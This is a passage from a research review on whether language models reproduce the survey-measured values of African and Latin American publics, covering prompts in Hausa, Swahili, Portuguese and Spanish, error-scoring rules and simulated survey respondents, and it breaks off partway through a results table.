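Most of the comparisons with African publics described so far used English prompts, although most of the people surveyed had answered in an African language. A model might come closer to Nigerian opinion if asked in Hausa. In *Cultural Fidelity in Large-Language Models*, Kazemi, Gerhardt and colleagues (2024) asked models survey questions in the languages of the original interviews, four of them from sub-Saharan Africa. The Columbia University researchers got the idea from a project in Paraguay, where people often told them that AI models don't understand Paraguayan values because they don't speak Guarani.

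### Twenty-one languages and 94 questions

The team chose 21 country-language pairs from wave 7 of the World Values Survey, preferring languages spoken mainly in one country and requiring at least 175 respondents per pair. The African pairs were Swahili in Kenya, Amharic in Ethiopia, Hausa in Nigeria and Shona in Zimbabwe. Native speakers compared each translated questionnaire with the English one and noted discrepancies, but the team kept the wording that respondents had heard.

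The researchers asked GPT-4-turbo and GPT-4o 94 questions, three times each. Every prompt combined a translated question with an instruction to respond as if answering the World Values Survey for a citizen of a particular country. The study therefore tests how well the models predict a public's answers in its own language, not what the models answer by default. For each question, the researchers compared the average of the three replies with the average answer of the people interviewed in that language. They counted the question as an error if the gap was at least half the human average. A country's error rate is the share of its questions counted as errors.

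GPT-4o did worst in countries including Nigeria, Zimbabwe, Ethiopia and Tajikistan. Kazemi and colleagues map the error rates in three bands, and the three African countries are presumably in the highest, 30 to 45 per cent, which would mean about 28 to 42 errors in 94 questions. GPT-4o did better in Kenya than the team expected. Overall, the error rate was more than five times higher for the languages with the least online text than for those with the most.

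To measure online text, the team used each language's share of the world's websites:

| Language and country | Share of websites | Native speakers | Native speaker's comment on the translation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swahili, Kenya | 0.0015% | 5.3 million | "Imani" does not fully imply religion |
| Amharic, Ethiopia | 0.0006% | 35 million | None listed |
| Hausa, Nigeria | 0.0001% | 54 million | "Ta'addanci" means terrorism, not simply crime |
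| Shona, Zimbabwe | 0.0001% | 6.5 million | Some wording is unfamiliar and not quite right |

Greek has a quarter as many native speakers as Hausa and 5,000 times its share of websites.

The logarithm of this share accounted for 44 per cent of the variance in GPT-4o's error rates and 72 per cent in GPT-4-turbo's (correlations of about −0.66 and −0.85). These figures are imprecise because they rest on only 21 pairs. A conventional 95 per cent interval around the 44 per cent runs from roughly 10 to 72 per cent. Kazemi and colleagues attribute the lower figure for GPT-4o to OpenAI's use of new data and methods for languages other than English. Between GPT-4-turbo and GPT-4o, error rates for languages with little online text did improve by about 10 percentage points relative to the others, but partly because GPT-4o made more errors than GPT-4-turbo in well-resourced languages, especially American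 English.

The team also left out Mandarin, because the Chinese questionnaire lacked 18 of the questions and censorship shapes much Chinese online text. In an earlier analysis, Mandarin had produced more errors than its web presence predicted, and dropping a case that does not fit tends to raise the share of variance explained. The objection about censorship would also apply to Ethiopia, which the team kept.

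Some of the 94 questions have little to do with values. Seven are about how often robberies, drug sales and similar things happen in the respondent's neighbourhood, and ten are about how often votes are counted fairly, voters are bribed and so on. Security was one of three subjects on which the models did noticeably worse in the less-resourced languages, along with ethical norms and political systems. A model that misjudges street crime in Harare lacks local knowledge, but it doesn't necessarily misrepresent Zimbabweans' values.

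The list also omits the questions on homosexuality and the importance of God, where a large gap would be least surprising. The team had to drop 17 questions that lacked results from at least one country, and Nigeria and Zimbabwe were among the countries with missing results. Including those questions might have raised the error rates for African countries.

### A scoring rule that depends on the direction of the scale

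The permitted gap is half the human average, so it is narrow where people choose low numbers and wide where they choose high ones. The survey's designers chose which answers get low numbers. The table shows two invented questions on a scale from 1 to 10, each scored with the original numbering and then with the numbering reversed, so that 1 becomes 10 and 2 becomes 9.

| Question | Human average | Model's answer | Gap | Half the human average | Result |
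|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2 | 3.1 | 1.1 | 1 | Error |
| First, reversed | 9 | 7.9 | 1.1 | 4.5 | Match |
| Second | 8 | 4.5 | 3.5 | 4 | Match |
| Second, reversed | 3 | 6.5 | 3.5 | 1.5 | Error |

Only the model's answer to the first question counts as an error, although its answer to the second is three times as far from the public's. Reversing the numbers swaps these results, even though nobody's opinion has changed.

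The direction of the scale can also decide whether a model's answer counts as an error when the comparison is with real survey answers. On the duty to care for an ill parent, where 1 means strong agreement and 5 strong disagreement, Kenyans average about 1.9. A model that chose the middle option, 3, would be off by 1.1, which counts as an error because it is more than half of 1.9. If 5 had meant strong agreement, the Kenyan average would be 4.1, and the same choice would not count as an error because 1.1 is well under half of 4.1.

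This rule probably inflates the error rates of socially conservative publics. The survey asks how justifiable abortion, divorce and sex before marriage are, from 1 ("never") to 10 ("always"). A public that condemns them has a low average, so a model has to come very close to match it, whereas a model can be two points off and still match a divided public, whose average is near the middle. Ethical norms were one of the subjects with a wider gap between languages, and some of that gap may come from the rule. The rule is unlikely to explain all of it, because Kenyans are about as opposed to abortion as Nigerians are.

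Kazemi and colleagues acknowledge that the 50 per cent threshold is arbitrary, and they tried others. The link with web presence grew stronger up to a threshold of about 60 per cent and then weakened. At 10 per cent, nearly every language had a high error rate. All these thresholds are percentages of the human average, so none removes the dependence on direction. An earlier version of the analysis would have avoided that dependence by converting every question to a scale from 1 to 10 and counting gaps of three points. The team abandoned that method because the type of scale then affected the error rate.

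### Why Swahili did better than its web presence predicts

Swahili and Hindi had lower error rates than their shares of websites would predict. Kazemi and colleagues suggest that the models could learn about Kenya and India from English text, since English is widespread in both countries. This explanation is plausible but incomplete, because English is also an official language in Nigeria and Zimbabwe, which had some of the highest error rates.

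Swahili may have more resources than a count of websites suggests. The figure of 5.3 million covers only native speakers, and many people across East Africa speak it as a second language. Researchers have also worked on it more than on Amharic or Hausa. *The African Languages Lab* (2025), which describes a project to collect data in African languages, lists 617 publications on Swahili in its widest count, compared with 338 on Amharic, 261 on Hausa and 1,980 on Hindi. OpenAI's models could evidently work in Swahili. On an exam covering 57 subjects, GPT-4 answered 78.5 per cent of the questions correctly in machine-translated Swahili and 85.5 per cent in English, according to company figures that Kazemi and colleagues quote.

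The study's design is another possible explanation. In Nigeria the team used only the interviews in Hausa, the main language of the largely Muslim north, and left out those in Igbo and Yoruba. But they still prompted for the answers of "a citizen of Nigeria". A model that predicted the average Nigerian perfectly could therefore score badly against these respondents. The Ethiopian average likewise leaves out people interviewed in Oromo, and the Zimbabwean average leaves out those interviewed in Ndebele or English. The Kenyan average may also leave people out, since Wedgwood and colleagues list English among the interview languages there. Nobody has tested how much this matters, but it would favour Kenya if Swahili interviews make up a larger share of the Kenyan sample than Hausa interviews do of the Nigerian one.

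### Little text, faulty translation, restricted media or the country itself

Kazemi and colleagues report a correlation and do not claim that scarce text causes the errors. At least four causes could produce the same pattern.

The most obvious problem is scarce text. A model trained on little Hausa may misread the question, and its training data will also contain few opinions from Hausa speakers. *Mind the Language Gap*, from Stanford University's AI institute, HAI, adds that the available text in languages such as Swahili is often poor in quality and unrepresentative of their speakers. Amharic is written in a non-Latin script, and ChatGPT did particularly badly at sorting news articles in African languages with such scripts.

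A translation error should not by itself make the model's answers differ from respondents', because both were given the same wording. If the Hausa questionnaire has "terrorism" where the English one has "crime", both were asked about terrorism. The error would make Nigerian answers hard to compare with those from other countries, but that is a separate problem. The model's answers could still differ if interviewers helped respondents understand odd Shona phrasing while the model responded to the literal wording. If a survey question is well known, the model might also have answered based on the English original.

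Restricted media could matter because people under censorship may not write what they think. Kazemi and colleagues note that Freedom House, an American organisation that monitors political rights, rates all four countries they single out for the largest deviations as "not free". This seems wrong for Nigeria, which Freedom House usually rates "partly free". People in Ethiopia or Zimbabwe may also not tell an interviewer everything they think about the government or the police, which would distort the survey answers too.

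Finally, the languages with few websites are spoken mostly in poor countries. The Columbia team did not control for national income or cultural similarity to rich countries, and they say either could affect the result. Income was the strongest predictor of a match in the worldwide regression by Qi and colleagues, so some of the apparent effect of language in the Columbia study may be an effect of the country.

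To separate the effects of country and language, a study has to keep the country fixed and change only the language. Kazemi and colleagues always changed both together, and they report no results for Nigeria or Kenya in English.

### English and Swahili prompts for the same Kenyans

GeoPoll, a company that sells phone surveys, made such a comparison for Kenya in *What do Bots Eat for Breakfast?* (Lau, Becker and Kibuacha, 2024). It interviewed 1,012 adults by phone, 93 per cent of them in Swahili, and wrote a persona prompt giving each respondent's age, sex, province, education, occupation and a few other traits. Two small models, Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-4o-mini, then answered the questionnaire as these people, once in English and once in Swahili.

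Most of the questions were about behaviour, such as what people had eaten the day before and which websites they used. The models' answers were very inaccurate. For example, 72 per cent of the Kenyan respondents had eaten cereals for breakfast, but at most 2 per cent of the simulated ones had. The simulated Kenyans hardly ever ate cereals at lunch or supper either, which suggests that the models had learned little about Kenyan food and also mishandled the list of options.

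Of these questions, the ones about humanitarian aid are the closest to opinion questions. The first two rows below give the average gap, in percentage points, between the models and the respondents across 13 food groups. The other rows give the share of real or simulated people who chose each answer.

| | Phone survey | Llama, English | Llama, Swahili | GPT-4o-mini, English | GPT-4o-mini, Swahili |
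|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average gap, breakfast | – | 31 | 38 | 26 | 30 |
| Average gap, lunch | – | 36 | 24 | 28 | 38 |
| Local authorities are among the most effective aid providers | 84% | 71% | 70% | 86% | 59% |
| Local charities are | 9% | 80% | 48% | 99% | 64% |
| United Nations agencies are | 7% | 80% | 69% | 98% | 92% |
| Received aid in the past two years | 8% | 17% | 4% | 21% | 91% |

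Lau and colleagues conclude that neither English nor Swahili was consistently better, and the table supports this. At lunch, Swahili prompts moved Llama's answers closer to the respondents' and GPT-4o-mini's further away. Over all nine options in the question on aid providers, GPT-4o-mini's average gap fell from 39 points in English to 27 in Swahili, while Llama's barely changed, from 27 to 26. Both models greatly overestimated the role of charities and the United Nations in both languages, so the prompt language did not cause this error.

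The language still had an effect. In Swahili, nine in ten of GPT-4o-mini's simulated Kenyans had received aid, compared with two in ten in English. Llama's answers in Swahili also didn't match its assigned personas. A quarter of the personas were manual workers, but none gave a manual occupation when asked, and only 16 per cent reported higher education instead of 31 per cent. These look like failures to understand Swahili, and they would add noise to any survey of values in that language.

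GeoPoll has a commercial interest in the result, because simulated respondents would compete with its surveys, and the paper recommends the company as a partner for improving the simulations. The phone survey is also imperfect. Only 2.7 per cent of the people in the random sample responded, and the company used quotas to match the census on age, sex and region. But a skewed sample cannot explain errors of 70 points.

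### Newer tests in African languages

Few studies from 2025 or 2026 appear to have tested models' values in an African language. Wedgwood and colleagues used seven languages but no sub-Saharan one. Liu and colleagues used eight, none of them African, and found that translation usually improved the match. They included only countries where the survey used a single language that the models also supported, so they could attribute any effect to that language. This rules out Nigeria, Ethiopia and Zimbabwe, and apparently Kenya. The Yoruba study by Dawson and colleagues, which had 90 respondents, remains one of the few other attempts. GPT-4o and GPT-4-turbo are several generations old, and newer models may well handle Hausa and Shona better.

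The best recent evidence on language and country concerns cultural knowledge. In *Do Language Models Understand Igbo Culture?*, Uzor, Lemofouet and colleagues (2026) gave eight models 296 questions about Igbo life in south-eastern Nigeria, including kinship, funerals and proverbs. They asked each question in English and in Igbo, with and without answer options. An Igbo linguist scored the models' explanations for 59 of the questions.

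The explanations were poor even in English. Switching to Igbo did not significantly change accuracy for six of the eight models, partly because most scores were already too close to zero to fall much further. Gemini 2.0 Flash was an exception, and its accuracy rose from 0.24 in English to 0.78 when the whole prompt was in Igbo, on a scale from 0 to 2. The quality of the writing usually fell in Igbo. For most of these models, the main problem was therefore a lack of knowledge about Igbo culture rather than the Igbo language.

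The results were different for multiple-choice questions, the format that value surveys use. Every model did worse in Igbo, but the drop ranged from about one percentage point for Gemini to 53 for Llama 3.3 70B, which fell from 99 per cent correct to 46. The high English scores also overstated what the models knew. On the 59 questions that the linguist scored, GPT-4o-mini picked the right option 87 per cent of the time but gave a fully correct explanation only 2 per cent of the time. A model might similarly choose the typical Nigerian answer to a survey question without being able to explain why Nigerians give it.

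Exact wording can matter even more than the choice of language. In *AfriSyCo*, Awuni, Gyening and Owusu (2026) asked seven open models factual questions in six African languages, including Hausa and Swahili. When a model answered correctly, they suggested a wrong option and recorded whether it switched. In Twi, a language of Ghana, one rephrasing of the suggestion cut the rate at which Qwen3 chose the wrong option from 70.8 to 4.2 per cent. Two sets of native speakers reviewed 36 translated prompts and settled on identical wording for only 23. Kazemi and colleagues relied on a single native speaker for each of their four African languages, so another reader might have flagged different faults in the Hausa or Shona questionnaire.

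## Spanish and Portuguese prompts compared with naming the country

Among the countries in the World Values Survey, a prompt in Shona points only to Zimbabwe, but one in Spanish could come from any of eleven Latin American countries, Puerto Rico or Spain, and one in Portuguese from Brazil or Portugal. Even a model that adapted perfectly to the prompt language would have to choose one of these populations or average over them, although Uruguayans and Guatemalans, for example, differ greatly on religion.

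The regional variety of Spanish used in a prompt does little to narrow down the country. According to *Dialect and Gender Bias in YouTube's Spanish Captioning System* (2026), Argentina and Uruguay share one variety, and another is spoken along the Andes from southern Colombia to northern Chile. Some of the differences between varieties are in pronunciation or intonation, which a typed question does not convey. The prompts for the vocabulary test in *Evaluating Geographic Lexical Knowledge in Large Language Models Across 21 Spanish-Speaking Countries* (2026) therefore tell the model which country it comes from.

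Other researchers compare models with speakers of a language as a group. *Whose Morality Do They Speak?* (2024) used 100 human responses for each of six languages, including Spanish. A good score on such a test would not show whether the model's values were closer to those of Mexicans or Chileans.

### Imagined surveys in Portuguese

In *Multilingual != Multicultural*, Rystrøm, Kirk and Hale (2025) left the country out of their prompts because users seldom mention their nationality. They wanted to know whose values a model reproduces when someone writes in Portuguese, Danish, Dutch or English. They tested three sizes of Google's Gemma 2 and three OpenAI models (GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o).

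The prompts asked the model to imagine surveying a group of people, such as ten chosen at random, and to write down their responses rather than give its own opinion. GPT-3.5 Turbo then labelled each response as for, against or neither. The value polarity score is the share in favour, leaving out responses labelled neither. If six imagined people support something, three oppose it and one does neither, the score is 6/9, or 0.67. For a real population, the score is the share of survey respondents on the favourable side of the scale's midpoint.

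Each model and each public has a list of scores, one per topic. Rystrøm and colleagues define the value match as the rank correlation between a model's list and a public's list. A constant gap between the two lists does not lower this correlation.

They then used a regression to test whether models that are better at a language also match its speakers better. In simplified form,

match = model's baseline + β₁ × consistency + β₂ × language ability

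where β₂ can differ for each language and model family. Consistency is the correlation between a model's scores and its own scores on the same topics in repeated trials. For Portuguese, greater language ability went with a closer match among the Gemma models. The estimate for the OpenAI models was also positive, at 0.089, but could easily be due to chance (p = 0.10). For Dutch, it was negative. Each of these slopes rests on only three models, so none is very secure.

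Consistency was a much stronger predictor, with a coefficient of 0.62. Repeated resamples of the human survey answers correlated with one another at 0.66 to 0.84, depending on the country. All the models were less consistent, especially outside English. Under the usual assumptions about random error, a model whose repeated scores correlate at 0.25 cannot correlate above 0.5 with any population's answers, even if its underlying answers match them exactly. The best match in the study was around 0.4, so some of the apparent distance from Brazilians and Portuguese is probably noise.

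A second regression compared how closely each model matched Americans with how closely it matched native speakers' home countries for the prompt language. Five of the six models were closer to Americans than to these local publics when prompted in Dutch, and three were when prompted in Danish, but none were when prompted in Portuguese. This is the most favourable result for prompt language in the region, but it does not show that the models resemble Brazilians. The local values for Portuguese come from Portugal as well as Brazil, and a model can be equally far from Americans and Brazilians.

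### Language and country tested separately

*LLMs and Cultural Values*, the study of ten models and 11 languages by Rigouts Terryn and Bulté, varied the language and the named country separately. Its only Latin American country is Brazil, and it has no Spanish prompts. Native speakers corrected the machine translations. The analysis compares three kinds of prompt:

- a question in the local language, with an instruction to answer as a human
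- a question in the local language, with an instruction to answer as, for example, a Brazilian person
- a question in English, with the same instruction to answer as a Brazilian person

The researchers also tried asking the question on its own but dropped this version from most of the analysis because the models answered sometimes as a person and sometimes as an AI. GPT-4, for example, sometimes rated leisure as not at all important, explaining that an AI does not need it. Default answers in other studies may include such replies, which don't reflect any culture.

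The table gives averages over the ten models. Variation between countries is the standard deviation of the country averages divided by their mean. The next two rows show how closely the differences between countries in the models' answers match those in people's answers, with 1 as a perfect match. The last two rows use 23 World Values Survey questions to compare the models' answers with those of people in the country the prompt was aimed at.

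| Measure | Local language only | Local language and country | English and country |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variation between countries, World Values Survey questions (people: 0.21) | 0.16 | 0.20 | 0.18 |
| Variation between countries, Hofstede questions | 0.21 | 0.24 | 0.15 |
| Correlation with human differences, World Values Survey | 0.23 | 0.38 | 0.44 |
| Correlation with human differences, Hofstede dimensions | 0.10 | 0.28 | 0.53 |
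| Correlation with the intended country's answers | 0.47 | 0.57 | 0.55 |
| Gain over prompts aimed at other countries | 0.08 | 0.16 | 0.16 |

Changing the language moved the answers about as much as naming the country did, but much less of the movement was toward the human answers. On the Hofstede questions, language alone produced more variation than an English country prompt, but almost none of it followed the human pattern except on individualism, where the correlation was 0.36 with language alone and 0.78 with an English country prompt. Eleven countries are too few for any single correlation to be precise, and the researchers report no significance tests. However, the English country prompt matched human answers better than language alone did on both questionnaires.

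Writing the prompt in the local language as well as naming the country brought no clear benefit. Rigouts Terryn and Bulté suggest that models have learned how cultures differ mainly from English text. That knowledge would help a researcher who can write prompts in English, but not someone in Guatemala City who asks for advice in Spanish without mentioning Guatemala.

Other evidence on changing only the prompt language is mixed. Durmus and colleagues found that questions in Russian still produced answers closer to those of Americans than of Russians, while Liu and colleagues found that translation usually improved the match.

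### Brazilian prompts, German and American answers

With almost every prompt, the models' answers correlated best with those of people in Germany, the Netherlands, the United States and Japan. The exceptions were prompts that named an Arab perspective, in English or Arabic, which produced answers closest to those of Iranians and Turks. Brazil shows how strong the usual tendency is:

| Prompt | Brazil | Germany | United States | Netherlands | Japan |
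|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Portuguese, as a human | 0.36 | 0.75 | 0.73 | 0.68 | 0.66 |
| Portuguese, as a Brazilian | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.59 |
| English, as a Brazilian | 0.40 | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.72 | 0.53 |

Naming Brazil in English improved the match with Brazilians by only 0.02 over prompts aimed at other countries, the smallest gain among the 11 countries. Prompts in Arabic or Chinese, with no country named, produced answers slightly closer to Brazilians' answers than prompts in Portuguese did (0.41 compared with 0.36). Asking in English for an Arab perspective also produced a closer match with Brazilians than asking for a Brazilian one. The models change their answers when prompted for Brazil, but the changes are hardly specific to Brazilians.

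These figures seem to contradict the finding that Portuguese prompts produced no American tilt, but several differences in method could matter. Rystrøm and colleagues asked for imagined people's opinions, classified them as for or against, and included Portugal in the local populations used for comparison. Rigouts Terryn and Bulté asked for one answer on a scale, compared it with Brazilian responses alone, and deliberately included ten moral questions on which countries differ widely. The second study is the better guide to Brazil, though its choice of questions probably makes the gap look larger than a whole questionnaire would.

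### Knowledge and stereotype in country prompts

A country prompt can draw on accurate knowledge for one question and fail on a closely related one. Brazilians rate the importance of religion at 1.74 on average, on a scale where 1 is "very important" and 4 "not at all important". The models' average was 2.50 in Portuguese with no country named, 1.78 in Portuguese with Brazil named, and 1.55 in English with Brazil named. On this question, naming the country worked well, with a slight overshoot in English. The averages over all three kinds of prompt were much further off on several other questions:

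| Question | Brazilians | Models prompted for Brazil |
|---|---|---|
| Homosexuality justifiable (1–10) | 4.95 | 9.85 |
| Abortion justifiable (1–10) | 2.51 | 5.51 |
| Parents beating children justifiable (1–10) | 4.38 | 1.38 |
| Children should learn obedience | 43% | 5% |
| Children should learn religious faith | 37% | 2% |
| Children should learn independence | 27% | 83% |
| Children should learn hard work | 55% | 17% |

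The models describe Brazilians as religious but almost never choose religious faith as a quality Brazilian children should learn. This may be partly because faith and obedience came near the end of a fixed list of 11 qualities. There is only weak evidence that the low figure for hard work reflects a stereotype of easy-going Brazilians. The figures for Germany and the Netherlands were nearly as low, and the models rated work as slightly more important to Brazilians than Brazilians did themselves.

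The clearest case of stereotyping concerns Japan. Only 25 per cent of Japanese respondents chose hard work as a quality for children, the lowest share among the 11 countries. The models chose it 51 per cent of the time when prompted in Japanese, and 73 per cent when an English prompt named Japan. Naming the country made the answers less like those of the Japanese public and closer to a stereotype. Some written replies were even cruder stereotypes. Gemini, answering as a Dutch person, described an ideal job leading bicycle tours past windmills and tulip fields, and Llama began several of its Russian answers with "Comrade".

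This study was not designed to measure what share of a country prompt's effect is stereotype. On the ten moral questions, the models' main problem was making countries look too much alike, not exaggerating their differences. The gap between the highest and lowest country averages was usually a quarter to half as large for the models as for people.

### How language changes the distances between countries

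Vicario and colleagues examined this flattening for language alone, using prompts to GPT-4o-mini that named no country. They ran 13 questions ten times each per language, asking whether certain acts are justifiable, and weighted the languages by their share of a country's interviews. In Kenya, the weights were 86 per cent English and 14 per cent Swahili, so the Kenyan results in the Columbia study are based on about one respondent in seven.

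The answers did vary by language, although languages with similar answers did not clearly belong to the same families. To find out whether this variation preserved real moral differences, the researchers calculated the distance between every pair of countries twice, once from people's answers and once from the model's:

distance = √(average of the squared differences between two countries' answers)

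Suppose people in one country rate divorce 8 and abortion 7, while people in another rate them 3 and 2. The distance between the countries is 5. If the model answers 7 and 6 in the first country's language and 6 and 5 in the second's, the distance between its answers is 1. The countries are still in the right order, but the gap between them is only one-fifth as large.

When Vicario and colleagues say the structure of distances changed, they mean that such gaps shrink for some pairs of countries and not for others. WEIRD and non-WEIRD countries moved closer together, mainly because of questions on sexuality, divorce, abortion and euthanasia. Distances within each group tended to grow slightly. Language also introduced differences that don't exist among people. The public in most countries rejects political violence, with little variation between countries, but the model's answers varied more.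 The researchers suggest that the model is sensitive to how severe the violence seems in each version of the question.

The researchers computed one set of model answers per language, so every Latin American country surveyed in Spanish gets the same set. The distance between the model's answers for Uruguay and Guatemala is therefore zero, regardless of what people in each country think. This would be a poor way to judge what the model knows about Guatemala, but it fairly represents what happens when users in both countries type the same question without saying where they live.

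The results come from one small model that is several generations old. *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) reached a similar conclusion from moral judgments in six languages. The judgments changed with the language but only partly followed known cultural patterns.

### Quechua, Guarani and Nahuatl

A prompt in an indigenous language would often identify a population more precisely than one in Spanish, but there seem to be no published tests of models' values in Quechua, Guarani, Aymara or Nahuatl. The largest multilingual test of moral choices is *Language Model Alignment in Multilingual Trolley Problems* (Jin, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2024). It asked 19 models whom a self-driving car with failed brakes should spare, and compared their choices with those of people who had answered similar dilemmas online. It used all 107 languages that its translation software supported, including Hausa,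 Shona and Haitian Creole, but none was an indigenous language of the Americas.

Jin and colleagues found no strong evidence that models match speakers of minor languages less well than speakers of major ones. Extending this finding to Quechua would be risky. The study asked whom to save in a car accident, such as a boy or an elderly man, and that choice has little to do with religion or family duty. Languages that the translation software doesn't cover may also have less text for models to learn from.

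A test in Quechua or Nahuatl would also lack a suitable human sample for comparison, because the World Values Survey's Latin American interviews left out people who speak only an indigenous language. Paraguay, where Guarani is an official language alongside Spanish, was not in the survey's seventh wave, so the complaint about Guarani that led to the Columbia study remains untested.

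## Simulated respondents from Kenya to Chile

A chatbot's default answers matter to someone in Nairobi or Santiago who asks for advice without mentioning where they live. Pollsters and market researchers instead want a model that can answer as Kenyans or Chileans would, so that simulated respondents can replace some of the interviews. For this purpose, a model's own leanings matter only if they make the simulated answers less accurate.

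Jian, Mou and colleagues (2026) ran the broadest test of such imitation in *Representational Equality in Cross-country Value Simulation*. They define representational equality as imitating every country's public about equally well, which doesn't require giving the same answers for every country. A model that imitated every public equally badly would meet this definition, so they also report average accuracy.

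### Fifty-nine countries and nine open models

The team used wave 7 of the World Values Survey and kept the 160 usable questions that interviewers had asked in all 59 countries being compared, which include the wave's four sub-Saharan and twelve Latin American countries. They divided each country's respondents into groups defined by two of four traits (sex, age, education and income), such as women aged 18 to 24. They then dropped groups of ten people or fewer and groups without counterparts in other countries, which left 2,420 groups, between 34 and 47 per country.

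Each persona prompt described one group. One example tells the model that it is from Ethiopia, is between 18 and 24 years old and has an income on the eighth of ten steps. Three practice questions about the sum of 1 and 1 then show the model that it should reply with a single letter. The researchers took the model's answer distribution from its token probabilities and defined accuracy as one minus the Jensen–Shannon divergence between that distribution and the group's real answers. They averaged accuracy within each of 11 subjects before averaging across them, so that social norms, with 42 questions, would count no more than religion, with four.

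All nine models are open and date from 2024 or earlier. Accuracy depended more on the model than on the country. Mean accuracy ranged from 0.538 for Qwen2.5-3B to 0.739 for GLM-4-9B, both Chinese models, while the gap between a model's best and worst country was between 0.096 and 0.140. The published gaps and ratios imply that GLM-4-9B scored about 0.80 for its best country and 0.66 for its worst. The two smaller Qwen models reached only about 0.60 for their best.

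A separate experiment suggests that these scores depend on more than a model's knowledge of countries. Jian and colleagues trained a version of Llama 2 on human preferences using two methods. Across the 59 countries, one resulting model scored 0.828, higher than any of the nine models in the main test, and the other scored 0.597. The higher-scoring method probably spread the model's answers more evenly, which tends to raise scores based on Jensen–Shannon divergence, rather than teaching it far more about Kenya or Peru. Across all the models they trained, preference training did not systematically improve accuracy or equality.

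Jian and colleagues' use of token probabilities may also understate how well the models can predict survey answers. For instruction-tuned models, Hu and colleagues got better predictions by asking for percentages than by using token probabilities. Jian and colleagues found that their results closely matched 100 sampled answers per prompt, but sampling draws on the same probabilities, so it would reproduce the same lopsided answers.

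Accuracy was higher for countries with higher income per head, more internet use, more innovation and better governance, and these correlations were statistically significant for most models. It also tended to be higher where Hofstede's scores show more individualism, more indulgence and less acceptance of unequal power. The individualism scores came from a 2015 release, before the 2023 revision. The researchers correlated each measure with accuracy separately, but rich countries usually also have good internet access and effective governments, so the results cannot show which of these matters. Qi and colleagues, by contrast, tried to separate income from the other parts of the WEIRD label.

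Sample size may explain part of the gap between countries. In the example prompt, the real answers of one Ethiopian group split 62.5 to 37.5 per cent, which could come from only 16 people. On a question with ten options, 16 people will leave several unchosen by chance, so even a model with perfect knowledge of Ethiopian opinion would lose points. Larger samples reduce this error. Canada had 4,018 respondents and the United States 2,596, compared with 1,230 in Ethiopia, 1,200 in Egypt and 1,000 in Chile.

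### Whether sub-Saharan Africa fares worst

The link with income suggests that Ethiopia and Nigeria would rank near the bottom, but the paper shows individual countries only as shades on a map, so their exact order is unclear. Jian and colleagues write that accuracy is higher for Australia, North America and Europe. They name Egypt, Jordan and Iraq as poorly simulated, though all three are richer per head than any of the four sub-Saharan countries in the survey.

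This agrees with the ranking by Liu and colleagues, in which Egypt and Jordan were also among the six weakest matches and no sub-Saharan country was. Kazemi and colleagues did find their highest error rates in Nigeria, Zimbabwe and Ethiopia, but their examples of the worst cases included no Arab country, and their scoring rule penalized conservative publics. On present evidence, models imitate some Arab publics worse than they imitate sub-Saharan ones.

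One possible reason is that people in these countries strongly agree with one another on some questions. More than 95 per cent of Iraqis said they trust their family completely, compared with about 60 per cent of Americans. GLM-4-9B predicted around 40 per cent for both. On more than half of all questions, its simulated Iraqis were closer to real Americans than to real Iraqis, which Jian and colleagues interpret as a drift towards the American public. But the model also underestimated the American figure by about 20 points, so the result could equally be explained by the model spreading its answers too evenly.

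The team examined whether more varied countries are harder to simulate and found no consistent link. However, they measured variety by how much groups within a country differ from one another. A country where every group is split in the same way would get the same score as one where everyone agrees, so the check leaves open whether strong agreement causes the errors. If it does, sub-Saharan publics should be hard to imitate on the questions where they are nearly unanimous. Everyone in the Ethiopian group from the example prompt, for instance, called religion very important.

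### Spanish prompts and related survey answers

For countries where people mainly speak Spanish, Arabic or Chinese, Jian and colleagues also asked the questions in that language, using the survey's own translations. The prompts still named the country. Using Spanish mostly improved accuracy but reduced it for Qwen2.5-3B. For four of the eight models tested, including GLM-4-9B and the largest Llama and Qwen models, the gains were fairly even across the language groups. For the other four, accuracy improved mainly for speakers of particular languages, so it was no more equal across countries than before.

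The clearest example comes from Jordan, where 90 per cent of people would choose security over freedom. When prompted in English, Qwen2.5-72B put all its probability on freedom, even though the prompt named Jordan. When prompted in Arabic, it put 79.2 per cent on security. The model had evidently learned something about Jordanian opinion that the English prompt failed to elicit. The paper has no equally striking Latin American case, and the team did not test Portuguese or any sub-Saharan language.

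Giving the model the group's real answers to three related questions before each new one worked more reliably. For the young Ethiopians, for example, the prompt gave their answers about friends, religion and work before asking about the importance of family. The table shows the results when a simple search program picked the three questions by the words they shared with the target question.

| Model | Mean accuracy, traits only | Gap between best and worst country | Mean accuracy, with related answers | Gap between best and worst country |
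|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4-9B | 0.739 | 0.140 | 0.768 | 0.082 |
| ChatGLM3-6B | 0.675 | 0.096 | 0.746 | 0.067 |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.642 | 0.108 | 0.607 | 0.070 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.628 | 0.135 | 0.711 | 0.099 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.627 | 0.101 | 0.710 | 0.078 |
| Llama-3-70B | 0.623 | 0.121 | 0.642 | 0.120 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.602 | 0.122 | 0.637 | 0.110 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.539 | 0.102 | 0.608 | 0.118 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.538 | 0.111 | 0.594 | 0.104 |

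Accuracy rose for every model except Llama-2-7B, the oldest Llama in the test. For GLM-4-9B, poorer countries gained the most.

The model's predictions depended on how the program chose the three questions. In one example, Qwen2.5-7B was asked how far Mexicans trust people of another nationality, and it put most of its probability on "trust somewhat". When the program picked related answers by shared words, the prediction moved closer to what Mexicans had said. When the model first wrote its own elaboration of the question and the program searched with that, the prediction moved back towards "trust somewhat". Jian and colleagues suggest that the elaboration carried the model's assumptions into the search, which returned material that confirmed them.

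The method is limited because it needs related answers from the same people whose other answers the model has to predict. It could help fill in questions that interviewers left out in Nigeria or Zimbabwe, but it could not replace a survey in Ghana, which did not take part in wave 7 and so has no related answers from that wave.

### Newer models on Kenya, Argentina, Colombia and Mexico

Wedgwood and colleagues tested more recent models against 13 publics, including these four. They measured how much closer each model came to a public under three prompt wordings than it did with its default answer in English. They asked the model to role-play, asked it for a prediction, or only stated the user's country, such as Kenya. The table gives averages over all 13 publics, on a scale where 1 is the greatest possible distance.

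| Model | Closer when the user states a country | Closer when the model plays a person | Closer when the model predicts a person | Total movement when predicting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.007 | 0.031 | 0.073 | 0.261 |
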